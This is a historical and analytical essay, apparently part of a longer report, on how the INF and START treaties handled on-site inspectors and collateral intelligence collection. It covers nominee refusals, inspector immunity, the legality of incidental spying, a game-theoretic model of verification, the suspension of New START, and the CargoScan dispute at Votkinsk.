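The United States used the INF version of these rules in June 1988, when it refused eight Soviet nominees. According to the Los Angeles Times, seven were on the list of resident inspectors for Magna. The eighth was on the short-visit list and possibly also the aircrew list; the newspaper's sources disagreed slightly about this.

Washington did not have to give a cause for refusing the seven. It needed one for the eighth man, and it had one, because the United States or an ally had earlier declared him persona non grata, the formal step by which a government expels a diplomat or keeps him out. The sources did not specify which country had done so, although the protocol made this important. An expulsion by Britain or Italy would have counted, because both were basing countries. One by Canada would not have. (Canada had expelled or barred 17 Soviet officials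 only the month before the article appeared.)

The sources told the newspaper that all eight men had past links to Soviet intelligence activities, though not necessarily against the United States. They offered no evidence that anyone had assigned the men to collect information at Magna. As a hypothetical example of how Washington might know about such links, one official said a man might have done intelligence work while posted to the Soviet embassy in Japan, and the Japanese might have reported it. Under the INF protocol, that work was enough to refuse him for Magna but not for short visits, because Japan was neither the host nor a basing country.

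American officials worried more about Magna than about any other site. The Soviets had agents and listening posts on both coasts but, one official said, "none in middle America. We want to keep it that way." Others feared that a Soviet engineer would buy equipment at a local electronics shop, modify it in his quarters and use it to eavesdrop on the surrounding area.

Each list reportedly had 200 names, so seven men made up 3.5 percent of the Magna list. The FBI estimated that intelligence officers held ten times that share of Soviet diplomatic posts. Moscow may have been sending mostly missile specialists, as Medvedev claimed, or the FBI may not have recognised some of the intelligence officers on the list.

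Washington may also have recognised other intelligence officers and accepted them. American intelligence agencies had long argued about whether to always keep known foreign agents out. An officer the FBI has identified can lead it to his contacts, and if he is refused, his replacement may be someone it doesn't know. One source said that officials refused such people "unless we want to let them in knowingly", in which case they either tried to compromise them or watched whom they met. The number of refusals is therefore a poor guide to how many intelligence officers Washington had found on the lists.

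As far as the newspaper could learn, Moscow did not complain about the eight. It also refused none of the roughly 450 Americans whom Washington had proposed, though some had been attachés in Moscow. Its silence is hard to interpret. It had no legal ground for objecting to the seven refusals, and a protest would have drawn attention to the men's careers. Soviet counterintelligence may also have wanted to watch familiar American officers. The only complaint the newspaper reported came from Soviet officials who said that the Americans searched Soviet inspectors' personal bags more thoroughly than Soviet officials searched American ones.

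These details all come from unnamed American sources. At a press conference the week before, Lajoie had described the three lists but declined to elaborate. The article does not name the eight men or describe the evidence against them. Better evidence may be hard to find, because Washington could refuse the seven without giving Moscow a written explanation.

### Immunity and private quarters

Once the host had admitted an inspector, it could do little to him directly, because he had a diplomat's immunity from prosecution and only his own government could waive it. Both protocols based this immunity on the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations.

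Resident inspectors also had inviolable living quarters, which host-country guards could not enter. The START negotiators agreed that attics and basements next to these rooms counted as part of them. They made an exception for the operations centre at the factory gates, where the host could ask the monitors to escort its people in. The protection of living quarters helps explain why both treaties let a host refuse resident inspectors so freely, since the host could not search an inspector's room after he had moved in.

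In return, inspectors had to respect local laws, stay out of the host's internal affairs and do no business for personal profit. If the host believed that someone had abused his immunity, the two governments had to consult on whether this was true. The inspecting government therefore took part in the decision and could deny the charge. The INF protocol also required both governments to work out together how to prevent a repetition, while START placed this duty on the inspecting government alone.

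For smaller breaches of the rules, a START escort could speak to the team leader. If they disagreed, each could put a statement in the inspection report.

The host's strongest remedy was to have an inspector removed. Under the INF protocol, if the host determined that an inspector had broken the conditions for inspections, his government had to strike him from the list of inspectors and take him out of the country immediately. The host did not need the other side's agreement. START kept this power but required the host to state its reason.

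A government whose inspector was removed lost that inspector but faced no other penalty. The treaties provided for no fines, and no court had jurisdiction. Graham and Ifft call such agreements "self-enforcing", meaning that the two governments had to settle any dispute between themselves. They could do so in the Special Verification Commission or its START counterpart, but neither body could impose a decision.

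### Was collateral collection legal?

The protocols' rules on inspectors' status and conduct neither permit collateral collection nor ban it by name. Whether it was legal depends on how one reads the more general clauses.

Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, make the best argument that intelligence collection by inspectors was illegal. They write that inspection protocols rest on the principle that "everything not explicitly allowed is banned." One of them, Nikolai Sokov, took part in the INF and START negotiations for the Soviet side, so at least some of the negotiators probably understood their work in roughly this way. The treaty texts give the principle some support. INF inspections had to follow the objectives that the treaty set for each type of visit, and START inspectors had to follow the protocol in carrying out their functions. An inspector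 who slipped away to copy a duty roster was clearly breaking the rules.

START also required the inspecting Party to ensure that its people used their visas "only for the purpose of conducting inspections or continuous monitoring activities." A government that sent an inspector with a list of intelligence questions was arguably giving him a second purpose. The INF protocol stated what the visas were for but did not place this duty on the inspecting government.

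A host could also appeal to its own law, since inspectors had to respect it and espionage was a crime in both countries. This argument works well against an inspector who steals documents but is much weaker against one who looks around a missile shed his escort has led him into.

All these arguments concern what an inspector does or what his government sends him to do, but much collateral collection requires no extra action. An inspector measuring a canister, as the treaty allows, may see that the roof leaks and the guards are very young. No rule required him to disregard this. The disclosure clause covered all the information he received, whether or not it was relevant to the treaty, and left it under his own government's control. If the negotiators had wanted to stop governments from using such observations, that clause was the obvious place to do so.

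The treaties dealt with the problem mainly by limiting what inspectors could see, through rules on equipment, cameras and movement. The most reasonable reading is therefore that an inspector broke the rules if he did something the protocol did not allow in order to gather information, but not if he reported what he noticed while doing his job. It is less clear whether a government could ask its inspectors to watch for something. The INF protocol had no rule that plainly covered such a request. Under START, a host could have pointed to the visa clause, but would have had trouble proving that anyone had made the request.

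An inspector who went beyond the permitted procedures also risked later prosecution, at least in theory. After he left the country, his immunity covered only what he had done in the exercise of his official functions. If he returned years later as a tourist, the host could argue that copying a duty roster was not an official function and put him on trial.

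## What did each side expect inspectors to learn, and why did it accept that?

American officials expected inspectors from both countries to look at more than the INF Treaty required, and some told reporters so months before the first inspection. One unnamed official told the Los Angeles Times it was "a given" that the Soviets would hide what Americans should not see and that the Americans would try to see it anyway. "And vice versa, of course," he added. Michael Krepon, who studied treaty verification at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, said there was "obviously a possibility for collateral intelligence collection," the technical term for this practice.

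### What each side wanted to see

The newspaper's sources said that American inspectors on a large base, where the treaty might cover only one or two buildings, would pay attention to the others. A fenced-off plant with a big open floor and its own rail line might be a place to build banned missiles. Once inspectors had noticed such a plant, satellites could watch it and analysts could pull old photographs of it from their files. Most of this was verification, since a hidden missile plant would have broken the treaty.

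Other items on the list had little to do with the treaty. Inspectors would try to judge how good the Soviet engineers were and find out who ran their programmes. They would note the types of radar on the ground, the antennas on parked bombers, and any power lines too heavy for a base's ordinary needs. At missile bases they would try to learn how ready and reliable the missiles were. They would also count the KGB troops, because the KGB guarded nuclear warheads until they were released to the military.

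Analysts also hoped to learn new "signatures", the visible features that identify a weapon or programme from a distance. Before the Cuban missile crisis, they had recognised Soviet jets being shipped to Cuba by the shape of their crates. An inspector who saw what stood next to a certain kind of building could tell satellite analysts what to look for elsewhere.

American agencies most wanted to understand Soviet production. They had estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 30 launchers for one class of shorter-range missile, but the Soviets then declared 82 in operation. Officials wanted to know how the agencies had missed so many. They hoped a civilian missile engineer on an inspection team might see enough of a factory to improve their model of Soviet output.

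American officials thought Soviet inspectors would be after technology. A senior Pentagon official expected them to look for traces of secret programmes, especially "stealth" technology, which hides aircraft and missiles from radar. He said they would not need to look for violations, because a reporter from Tass, the Soviet news agency, could learn of those by attending congressional hearings. Only a few buildings at the General Dynamics plant in San Diego made launchers for the banned cruise missiles, but another Pentagon official said that Soviet inspectors could enter every building there. The Soviets might also benefit from information on advanced computers and the radars that guide weapons to their targets, or from seeing how an efficient American factory was laid out.

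### Who would gain more?

Most experts the newspaper consulted saw no obvious advantage for either side. William Harris of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, predicted that the Soviets would gather more information but that the Americans would benefit at least as much. The United States was already an open country, so a given amount of new information would be worth more to the Americans.

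Some experts disagreed and thought the Soviets would gain slightly more if both sides found what they wanted, because American production techniques were worth more to Moscow than Soviet logistics were to Washington. "We have more to lose than gain in this key field of technology," one said. Neither he nor Harris offered any figures, but both could have been right, since Harris was comparing the total gains and the other expert was talking about technology.

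The CIA had come to a similarly mixed conclusion decades earlier. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) cites the agency's 1951 estimate of which side would benefit more from "collateral" information if inspectors checked a broad disarmament agreement. According to the paper's appendix, the CIA thought that detailed inspection of atomic research would help the Soviets a great deal, but that general observations, such as the state of the economy or the quality of training, would help the Americans more because Soviet society was so closed.

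The CIA had doubts about on-site inspections in the 1980s. In August 1985 its Arms Control Intelligence Staff sent the agency's director *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* (Shearer 1985), a study by an Air Force colonel who favoured inspections. Shearer argued that the Soviets could already follow American weapons programmes through congressional reports and trade journals. In the covering note, the staff asked why anyone would want a treaty so sweeping that it needed inspectors, when the other party was "inherently hostile and neurotic about secrecy and deception." During the INF debate, according to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA advised dropping on-site inspection altogether because of what Soviet inspectors might see. These doubts are evidence against the idea that Washington wanted inspections mainly as a cover for spying.

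### What Soviet officials said

Soviet officials talked mostly about what the Americans would learn. Coe and Vaynman collected several of their statements. In a 1959 proposal at the United Nations, the Soviet Union admitted that disarmament needed inspectors, but warned that until disarmament was complete, a rival could use the inspectors' information against the host's security. In talks on a nuclear test ban, Soviet negotiators objected that compulsory inspections would gather information irrelevant to verification, "in short, espionage."

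The Soviet leadership changed its mind about inspections in 1986. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze began telling the military that the American demands for inspection were "harmless enough." At a Politburo meeting that August on inspecting conventional forces in Europe, the diplomat Oleg Grinevsky argued that inspections would let the Soviet Union observe important things about American forces. Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that the Americans would find the Soviet divisions weak and disorganised and would "see all that shame." The political leaders outvoted him. Shevardnadze wrote in his memoirs that the resistance to inspection had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies."

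Grinevsky's remark is the closest Soviet match for the American official's "a given", but he made it in private and was talking about troops in Europe rather than missile factories. The list of technologies that Soviet inspectors supposedly wanted comes entirely from Americans. A Soviet list may exist in Russian archives, and it could be quite different.

### What did the inspectors actually learn?

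Documented examples of what inspectors learned are much harder to find than predictions. American intelligence was surprised to discover the 82 launchers, but it learned of them from data Moscow handed over under the treaty, before any inspector had visited.

Votkinsk is the best case, because the inspectors there regularly saw the SS-25, which The Moscow Times calls the "jewel in the crown" of the Soviet missile forces. But their measurements of it were part of verification. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviets also complained that the Americans' X-ray machine at the gate took images several centimetres larger than the two sides had agreed. Coe and Vaynman do not report what the extra centimetres showed.

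A Soviet defector claimed that Soviet visitors to American aircraft plants had worn shoes with sticky soles that picked up metal filings and revealed the alloys in use. The Los Angeles Times retold this as a warning about INF inspections, but the story rests on the defector's word, and the visits he described took place years earlier and were not treaty inspections. Washington's refusal of the eight Soviet nominees likewise shows only what American officials feared.

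Inspectors had limited opportunities. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) argues that a team can be expected to find only what its hosts are willing to show or cannot hide. Edward Ifft, a former deputy director of OSIA, admits in the Arms Control Association's *Iraq and the Value of On-Site Inspections* that inspections have produced few spectacular discoveries of violations, though he thinks this may be because they deter cheating. He was not writing about collateral collection. Successes there would leave even less trace, because an intelligence service would keep quiet about anything useful it learned from an inspector, and the host might never find out. The published record therefore supports only the modest claim that many people expected collateral gains and hardly anyone has documented one.

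### Why both governments accepted it

Both governments reduced the risk of inspections before accepting them. Early in the INF talks, the United States demanded inspections anywhere, at any time. As Moscow became more willing to agree, American officials began to picture Soviet inspectors in American factories. They nicknamed the anywhere, anytime proposal "Fruit Loops" because it would have let the Soviets inspect even the plant that made the cereal. The chief Soviet negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, soon boasted that his side would let inspectors into the missile factories, while the Americans wanted them only at the gates.

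*The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a sceptical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that on August 24, 1987 the Reagan administration stopped demanding short-notice visits to all facilities and sought them only at a small number of declared ones. William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Congress the following year that an unlimited right of inspection "unnecessarily places at risk U.S. national security interests." Both governments found the remaining risk acceptable for several reasons.

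Both sides had the same inspection rights, so a government that lost some secrets could at least hope to learn others in return. In the treaty's first three years, each side carried out all 60 of the short-notice inspections it was allowed, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Their gains were not necessarily equal, since the Soviets had four times as many sites on the lists.

Satellites could count missile silos, but the INF missiles were small, rode on mobile launchers and could move at night. Thomas Halsted, a former official of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, doubted that this made inspectors necessary. He argued in the Los Angeles Times that the Soviets had no reason to hide SS-20s when they could openly build SS-25s to hit the same targets. He also thought inspections might reduce confidence, because if a team found nothing, suspicious people would conclude that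 the Soviets had moved the evidence. His argument about motive was reasonable, but a treaty needed 67 votes in the Senate, and many senators did not believe that the Soviets would comply without being watched.

**By 1987 the two countries had been watching each other by satellite for a quarter of a century.** Moscow at first called American spy satellites illegal, then dropped the objection in 1963 without explanation. *Technology and politics*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), suggests that the Soviets had realised how useful their own satellites would be. Officially they still distinguished treaty monitoring from intelligence gathering, which a 1979 Soviet article called unlawful. In practice nobody could separate the two, because the same radio signals from a missile test showed the missile's throw-weight, which the SALT II treaty limited,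 and helped analysts estimate its accuracy, which no treaty limited.

Inspectors added to a flow of information that neither side could stop. Moscow tolerated satellites partly because interfering with them was difficult, but it could have kept inspectors out simply by refusing to sign a treaty.

Each side hosted the other's inspectors and could retaliate against abuse by restricting them. Retaliation was much harder with satellites. In the 1960s the United States began work on an anti-satellite weapon partly to deter the Soviets from attacking its own satellites. The threat of restrictions would have discouraged flagrant abuse of inspections, but there is little direct evidence that either government reasoned this way about inspectors. In the dispute over baggage searches, the Los Angeles Times reported Soviet complaints but no retaliation.

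Neither government drew public attention to the danger of spying by inspectors, the Los Angeles Times reported, because neither wanted to give its own conservatives an argument against this treaty and the next one. There was also a precedent for official silence. From 1961 to 1978 American officials refused even to admit that they photographed the Soviet Union from space, and SIPRI thinks their silence made it easier for Moscow to accept the practice. Officials did discuss spying by inspectors quite freely with reporters, but only anonymously.

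Each side probably accepted what the other's inspectors would learn mainly because it valued verification and the inspection rules had been narrowed. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, wrote that the closer the United States came to certainty about Soviet behaviour, the more it had to put its own secrets at risk, and that at times this looked like "a very expensive trade off."

### Coe and Vaynman's model

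Coe and Vaynman generalize Glitman's problem into a theory of why arms control is rare. An agreement must let each side see enough to know that the other is complying, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned. Inspectors might, for example, recruit agents or find targets for an attack. A state can therefore knowingly give up some secrets and still benefit from the agreement, if the loss does not shift the military balance too far.

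In their model one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. An agreement that deters cheating is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and k is what the effort costs. W is what the cheating state could get from a conflict once it had the new weapons, and V is what it gets if the other side catches and punishes it. The left side is what the cheating state stands to lose. S is the value that the agreement creates by sparing both states an arms race, and the bracket is the chance that the cheating comes to light, either because the new weapons appear or because monitoring catches the effort first. The chance of such a catch is τ. (δ is slightly less than 1 and discounts the future.)

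Better inspections raise τ, so this condition sets a minimum quality for inspections. But better inspections may also raise what the inspecting state could win in a war or an arms race, which sets a maximum. The inspecting state could exploit its new knowledge, and the inspected state could shut the inspectors out and arm openly. If the payoffs from these two options together exceed the value of keeping the peace, no division of the benefits will satisfy both states. An agreement is possible only when the minimum is below the maximum.

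In the model, if inspections revealed only whether each state was complying, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make the inspections thorough enough. The model's main obstacle to agreement is therefore the other information that inspections reveal, rather than distrust.

Here is an invented example. Arden is an open country and Borland a secretive one. A treaty would be worth 50 points to each, and an arms race without it would leave each with 40. A state that cheats gets 60 if it escapes detection and 40 if the other side catches it. Cheating stops paying once the chance of detection reaches one half, since half of 60 plus half of 40 is 50. The two countries consider two sets of inspection rules:

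| Inspection rules | Chance of catching cheating | Borland's points if it breaks the treaty and uses what it learned in Arden | Arden's points if it breaks the treaty and uses what it learned in Borland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors enter the factory | 90% | 42 | 65 |
| Inspectors stay at the gate | 60% | 41 | 45 |

Arden accepts inspectors in its factory because its newspapers have already printed most of what they would see, and Borland would still get more from keeping the treaty (50 points) than from breaking it (42). Borland refuses the same rules because its missile factory shares a site with its air-defence headquarters, and after a few visits Arden could get 65 points by breaking the treaty. Borland could not prevent this by giving Arden a larger share of the treaty's 100 points, since that would leave Borland with at most 35, less than it gets from an arms race. If inspectors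 stay at the gate, they still catch enough cheating and Arden no longer gains by breaking the treaty, so both countries can sign.

The INF Treaty followed a similar course in Coe and Vaynman's account. Both sides thought the danger severe in the first round of talks and mild in the second, after the Americans had settled for monitoring the gate of a single factory and the Soviet leaders had decided that their generals were mostly hiding incompetence. The model also fits the 1920s, when the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count, but never agreed to limit armies or air forces. Britain opposed the inspections that such limits would have needed, partly because it had much the same worry as Akhromeyev, that they would reveal what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

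The theory's weakness is that nobody can measure the danger independently of what officials said about it. Officials who want a treaty, as Gorbachev did, have a reason to call the risk mild. Halsted's argument raises another problem, because the model implies that satellites might have been enough if the Soviets had little temptation to cheat. Domestic politics probably explains part of the outcome. Vaynman's later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

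### The end of New START inspections

New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, let each side make 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, not fear of spying. In August 2022 Russia formally suspended all inspections on its territory, Janes reports. The Russian Foreign Ministry complained at the time about a lack of reciprocity, saying that Western travel restrictions were keeping its inspectors out of the United States. That November Russian officials called off a meeting on the problem, on orders from the highest "political level", according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*.

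On February 21, 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the whole treaty, and this time he talked about what inspectors might see. He said NATO specialists had helped equip the drones that Ukraine had used to attack Russian bomber bases. "And so now they also want to inspect our defence facilities?" he asked, as translated in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia suspends participation in New START Treaty* (2023). He mentioned newly deployed missiles and asked whether inspectors would "poke their noses there" too, according to Federal Times' *Russia suspends only remaining major nuclear treaty with US*.

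This is close to the danger in Coe and Vaynman's model, in which one side uses inspections to prepare attacks on the other. But Putin did not accuse any inspector of this, and none had visited for three years. He also had other grievances, and in the same speech he accused the West of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine, according to The Independent. The Foreign Ministry claimed that the United States was itself violating the treaty, though it promised that Russia would stay within the limits on warheads, according to RFE/RL (2023).

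Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Nuclear bluffing* (2023) dismissed Putin's outrage over inspections as pretence. The newspaper argued that the treaty no longer mattered much to Moscow because Russia's arsenal was shrinking anyway as old weapons wore out. American satellites could also photograph the bomber bases without inspectors. Putin justified suspending the treaty partly by citing fear of collection, but it is unclear whether that fear influenced the decision, which the war in Ukraine is enough to explain.

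Most of the reasons for tolerating inspections in 1988 had gone by then. Russia no longer believed it had equal access, and it seems to have put less value on verification. A leader who might once have kept quiet about spying now had a political use for the subject. The suspension also endangered the exchange of data on warheads and missile sites, which Chatham House's *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech* (2023) described as a further loss beyond the inspections. The treaty expired in February 2026, and its terms allowed no further extension. Better inspection rules would not have been enough to replace it because, as Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out, two rivals have to be open to a deal before they can solve the problem of espionage.

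### Inspections without inspectors

Three months before New START expired, the Federation of American Scientists and Princeton University published *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda 2025), a plan for verification without any visits. It proposed that the United States and Russia keep the treaty's limits, resume their data exchanges and verify compliance by satellite. Each side would make its forces easier for the other to check from space, for instance by opening silo doors as a satellite passed over and painting identifying codes on bombers and mobile launchers. The two governments could sign a treaty or make an informal arrangement. The plan cites SALT II as a precedent, because both countries observed it without inspectors until 1986, although the Senate never ratified it.

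Warheads are harder to count from space. A host could uncover the re-entry vehicles on a missile during a satellite pass, but satellite images would not distinguish real warheads from decoys, so the count would give only an upper limit. The two sides could instead agree to count every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads. Morić and Korda accept that some uncertainty would remain, but they think the system would reveal a large build-up and that neither country has a military need for one.

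The plan would remove foreign officers, who might notice more than they were sent to count, and let the host choose what to uncover and when. It would not end collateral collection, because a satellite that photographs an open silo also photographs the roads and fences around it. It also could not establish what a closed canister contained, which the Americans had gone to Votkinsk to find out.

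## How did hosts limit what inspectors could learn?

Hosts could limit what inspectors learned by deciding what inspectors carried in, who escorted them, which crates they opened and who operated the camera. The INF inspection protocol outlined these controls. American and Soviet experts worked out the procedures in the spring of 1988, and the two governments applied them provisionally until they signed a detailed agreement on December 21, 1989. The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* contains the text, which specifies even the make of the flashlights.

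### On arrival

Each time a team brought equipment into the country, escorts examined it at the point of entry, in front of the inspectors, for anything that could be used for a purpose unconnected with the treaty. If an escort objected to an item, a team leader who disagreed could explain what it was for. If the escort still objected, both wrote down their views for their governments, and the item went back to the aircraft or into locked storage.

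Inspectors could bring only agreed equipment, mostly basic surveying tools. Each American inspector was allowed measuring tapes, a plumb bob, a flashlight, a compass and a roll of tape seals that showed tampering. Each team also had four portable scales and a case of camera gear. The inspectors could measure and weigh almost anything they came across, but they had no equipment for recording radio signals or analysing metals. An equipment check would probably have missed the sticky-soled shoes in the Soviet defector's story.

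Both governments were warier of radiation detectors. Before the Americans could use any, they had to bring three into the Soviet Union. The Soviets chose one to buy and had 30 days to study it before deciding whether to accept the type. Because the Soviets chose, the Americans could not easily have set aside an untampered detector for them. Soviet technicians could also partly disassemble the other two if they did no damage, and the Americans could test those detectors afterwards. At a base, the team could take readings at up to ten points beneath a canister and four along its top. These readings were enough to tell an SS-25 from an SS-20, but probably too few to reveal much about how the warhead was built.

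Equipment for the monitored factories stayed for years, so hosts examined it for longer. The inspecting Party had to send an inventory ten days before delivery and hand over installation drawings and operating manuals. The hosts could watch the equipment being installed and used, and the inspecting Party had to remove it from the country if it proved capable of anything other than monitoring. When the Soviets flew a prefabricated monitoring building to Utah in July 1988, American officials inspected it at the airport, according to the official history on the Federation of American Scientists site.

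Resident inspectors could visit their embassy up to once a week. On those trips the hosts could search all personal baggage but not papers, so inspectors could safely carry notebooks but not gadgets.

### Escorts and fences

Escorts controlled inspectors' movements, except where the protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, gave inspectors a specific right. The escorts had to include people from the site, who could answer questions and presumably knew what the hosts did not want inspectors to see. If a team split up, its groups communicated using equipment that the hosts supplied and controlled. At Votkinsk and Magna, drivers also counted as escorts.

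A week before the first Soviet team reached Magna, Lajoie told the Utah press that Americans would accompany the visitors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more," according to the history reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Escorts attended the measurements at both factories. This protected the host from unauthorised snooping, but it also helped the inspectors, because a host that had watched a measurement and signed for it could hardly dispute the figure later. Escorts were much less effective at preventing casual observation, since an inspector steered away from a corridor could still count the guards he passed.

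The treaty's data memorandum fixed the boundaries of each site. Inspectors could establish what was inside them but had no right to ask about neighbouring buildings. At Votkinsk the boundary was a 4.7-kilometre perimeter, which the Americans could patrol on foot but not cross. Ritter writes in Truthdig that teams walked it twice a day, on a trail that he and the rest of the advance party had cut through underbrush and swamp. Under the 1989 agreement they had to announce each patrol, and they could use it only to check that the perimeter was intact and that nobody had moved anything over or through it, not to study the factory.

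### Crates, rooms and cameras

Within a site, inspectors could look only into spaces big enough to hold a missile or another item covered by the treaty. A container counted as big enough only if each of its dimensions was at least 99 percent of the item's.

Suppose the item in question is a missile three metres long, one metre wide and one metre high, weighing four tonnes (these figures are invented). The inspectors measure the outside of a crate and find that it is 2.5 metres long, too short to hold the missile, so it stays shut. A second crate is 3.2 metres long and 1.2 metres wide and high, so it could hold the missile. The host can either open it or let the inspectors weigh it. If it weighs less than 3.88 tonnes, which is 97 percent of the missile's weight, it also stays shut. The inspectors then know that the missile is not inside and have learned only the weight of whatever is. If they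 had not brought scales, the host would not have had to open the crate instead.

Inspectors also had no right to search a space that no missile could get into, and if they could see from the doorway that a room held no missile, they went no further. They could look at the outside of a treaty missile and measure it, but they could not ask to see its guidance system.

The inspecting team brought the cameras, but the hosts operated them. At the inspectors' request, an escort photographed a suspicious object on instant film, with a measuring rod beside it for scale, and made two prints, one for each side. The host could take test photographs first and keep them. The inspectors got a photographic record that both sides had seen being made, while the host knew exactly which pictures were leaving the country and could keep a neighbouring machine out of the frame.

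Resident inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometres from the site, but only for leisure and with their escorts' permission. Phyllis Sanders, an American nurse who arrived at Votkinsk in February 1991, wrote in a letter reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists that thirty people lived on about two and a half acres. According to her letter, they had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave the compound, the Soviets refused about as often as they agreed, and an escort always came along. She still attended an Easter service and dinners at a dacha with Soviet officials.

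In Utah, the Soviet inspectors received many invitations, and their team chief decided which to accept. OSIA staff drove them to service clubs and sports events, but private home visits were not allowed, according to the Federation of American Scientists. These outings made long postings bearable but did not contribute to verification. In allowing them, each host country accepted that inspectors would learn something about the local roads and people.

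### The CargoScan dispute

At Votkinsk, American inspectors could not use the size rules to distinguish a canister holding an SS-20 from one holding an SS-25, and they could have only eight canisters opened a year. For the rest, they wanted to use an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which the treaty allowed in general terms. A cable pulled the railcar slowly past a narrow X-ray beam, producing an image from which inspectors could measure the missile's second stage. The agreed resolution was 7.2 millimetres per pixel, so the 20-centimetre difference in length between the two missiles' second stages would cover about 28 pixels, but a part a few millimetres across would probably not show up.

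An X-ray of the missile's second stage could reveal something about how the Soviets had built it. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reports that Moscow wanted to be sure the X-ray machine photographed no more of the missile than it needed to establish the dimensions. The Soviets also worried about what powerful X-rays might do to a missile full of solid fuel. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, mentions both fears in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015).

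The machine was still behind schedule in June 1989, a year after the treaty took effect. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials had not approved its technical documents and Soviet engineers had not finished its buildings. Ritter puts most of the blame on his own side, saying that it failed to supply documentation the treaty required and that Sandia was slow to get the machine ready. Both accounts may be right, since Soviet officials could hardly approve documents they had not received. Senator Jesse Helms, who had opposed the treaty, used the delay to argue for abandoning it.

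The Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990, tested it and declared the system ready. In late February Soviet officials objected to storing data on magnetic tape, to the joint operating procedures and to the safety arrangements. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each objection, citing the treaty and the new agreement, but the Soviets did not accept his answers.

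On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the gate. According to the official history, which gives the fullest account, Peterson's inspectors made their usual measurements and he asked for a scan, which the Soviets refused. The two sides agreed to move the railcar into a heated inspection building in the American compound, where it stayed for more than a week while their governments talked. Two armed Soviet soldiers always accompanied a missile, and a Washington newspaper column claimed that the guards had drawn pistols on the Americans. Lifflander, who was there, denies this and remembers the guards putting their rifles on the floor while the Americans threw a toy football around.

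On the evening of March 9, the Soviets announced that the missile was leaving. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights, and he called for photographs. He also asked the Soviets to open the canister, and they did. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, so it appeared to be an SS-25. Later that day, two more railcars left with missiles that the Americans had measured by hand but not scanned.

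(The Los Angeles Times reported that all three left on the Saturday, which was March 10. Lifflander agrees with the official history that the first left on Friday the 9th. The newspaper also wrote that the two sides had signed the agreement on the machine more than a year earlier, perhaps confusing it with one from December 1988 on how the Special Verification Commission would work.)

Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze. Delegations from both capitals then spent five days at Votkinsk with the people who ran the site. They agreed on technical and operational steps that met the Soviet concerns. According to the official history, these steps did not reduce what CargoScan could do under the December agreement. The Soviets accepted the system as operational, and by the end of March the Americans were scanning missiles leaving the site.

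Participants disagree about how serious the matter was. Ritter says the Americans declared the Soviet actions to be treaty violations, but Lifflander says Washington called the incident an "ambiguity." Peterson may well have used stronger words at the gate than Washington did afterwards. The Soviets had a grievance too, since the Defense Ministry was fining the factory for late delivery. Lifflander recalls them asking, half-jokingly, whether the Americans would help with the $27,000 in fines, while Ritter says they presented a bill.

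The Soviets' willingness to open the canister fits their stated fear of exposure. They let Americans look at the missile, as the treaty plainly required, but resisted a machine that could record images of the inside of the stages on tape. Analysts in Washington could study those images for years, whereas an inspector with a flashlight could take home only what he remembered. Bureaucratic caution would also explain much of the Soviet behaviour, as would annoyance at the Americans for telling them that the machine was ready.

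The Americans could have faced the same problem at Magna, where the Soviets had the right to install their own X-ray machine but had chosen not to. The 1989 agreement required the Soviets to describe, before installing one, the features that would keep it from imaging any part of a missile that the two governments had agreed to exclude. The Americans presumably wanted this clause to keep details of their own rocket motors secret.

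### Preparing the Hercules plant

Magna was an unusual inspection site because a private company owned it. The Hercules Corporation was still making rocket motors there, and 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the monitored area each week. The Soviets had the right to watch every vehicle that left.

Much of the preparation was fencing and roadbuilding. Hercules and OSIA's small local detachment, under Lieutenant Commander James Szatkowski, arranged for a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around the 185 acres where the company had made Pershing II motors. The government built a single road out of this area for any vehicle big enough to carry a treaty item. The Soviet inspectors were posted beside that road, so they could do their job without entering the plant. They received diagrams of the perimeter and photographs of the kinds of vehicles they would see. OSIA and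 the company also trained all employees and senior managers in the treaty and in security precautions.

Soviet inspectors at the road checked sizes with tape measures and a fixed rod. At first they could inspect cargo longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, the size of the Pershing II's first stage. The 1989 agreement cut the length to 3.25 metres, so they could inspect more vehicles. The Americans also agreed to show them every missile stage of that size, on the understanding that nobody would X-ray it. Soviet inspectors in anti-static suits therefore saw current American rocket motors up close, but only from the outside.

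Lajoie thanked Hercules for its cooperation after what the official history calls, without explanation, "a difficult start." A company with its own secrets and delivery dates had plenty of reasons to dislike the arrangement. It got no equivalent access to a Soviet competitor, because the reciprocal access, at Votkinsk, went to the government.

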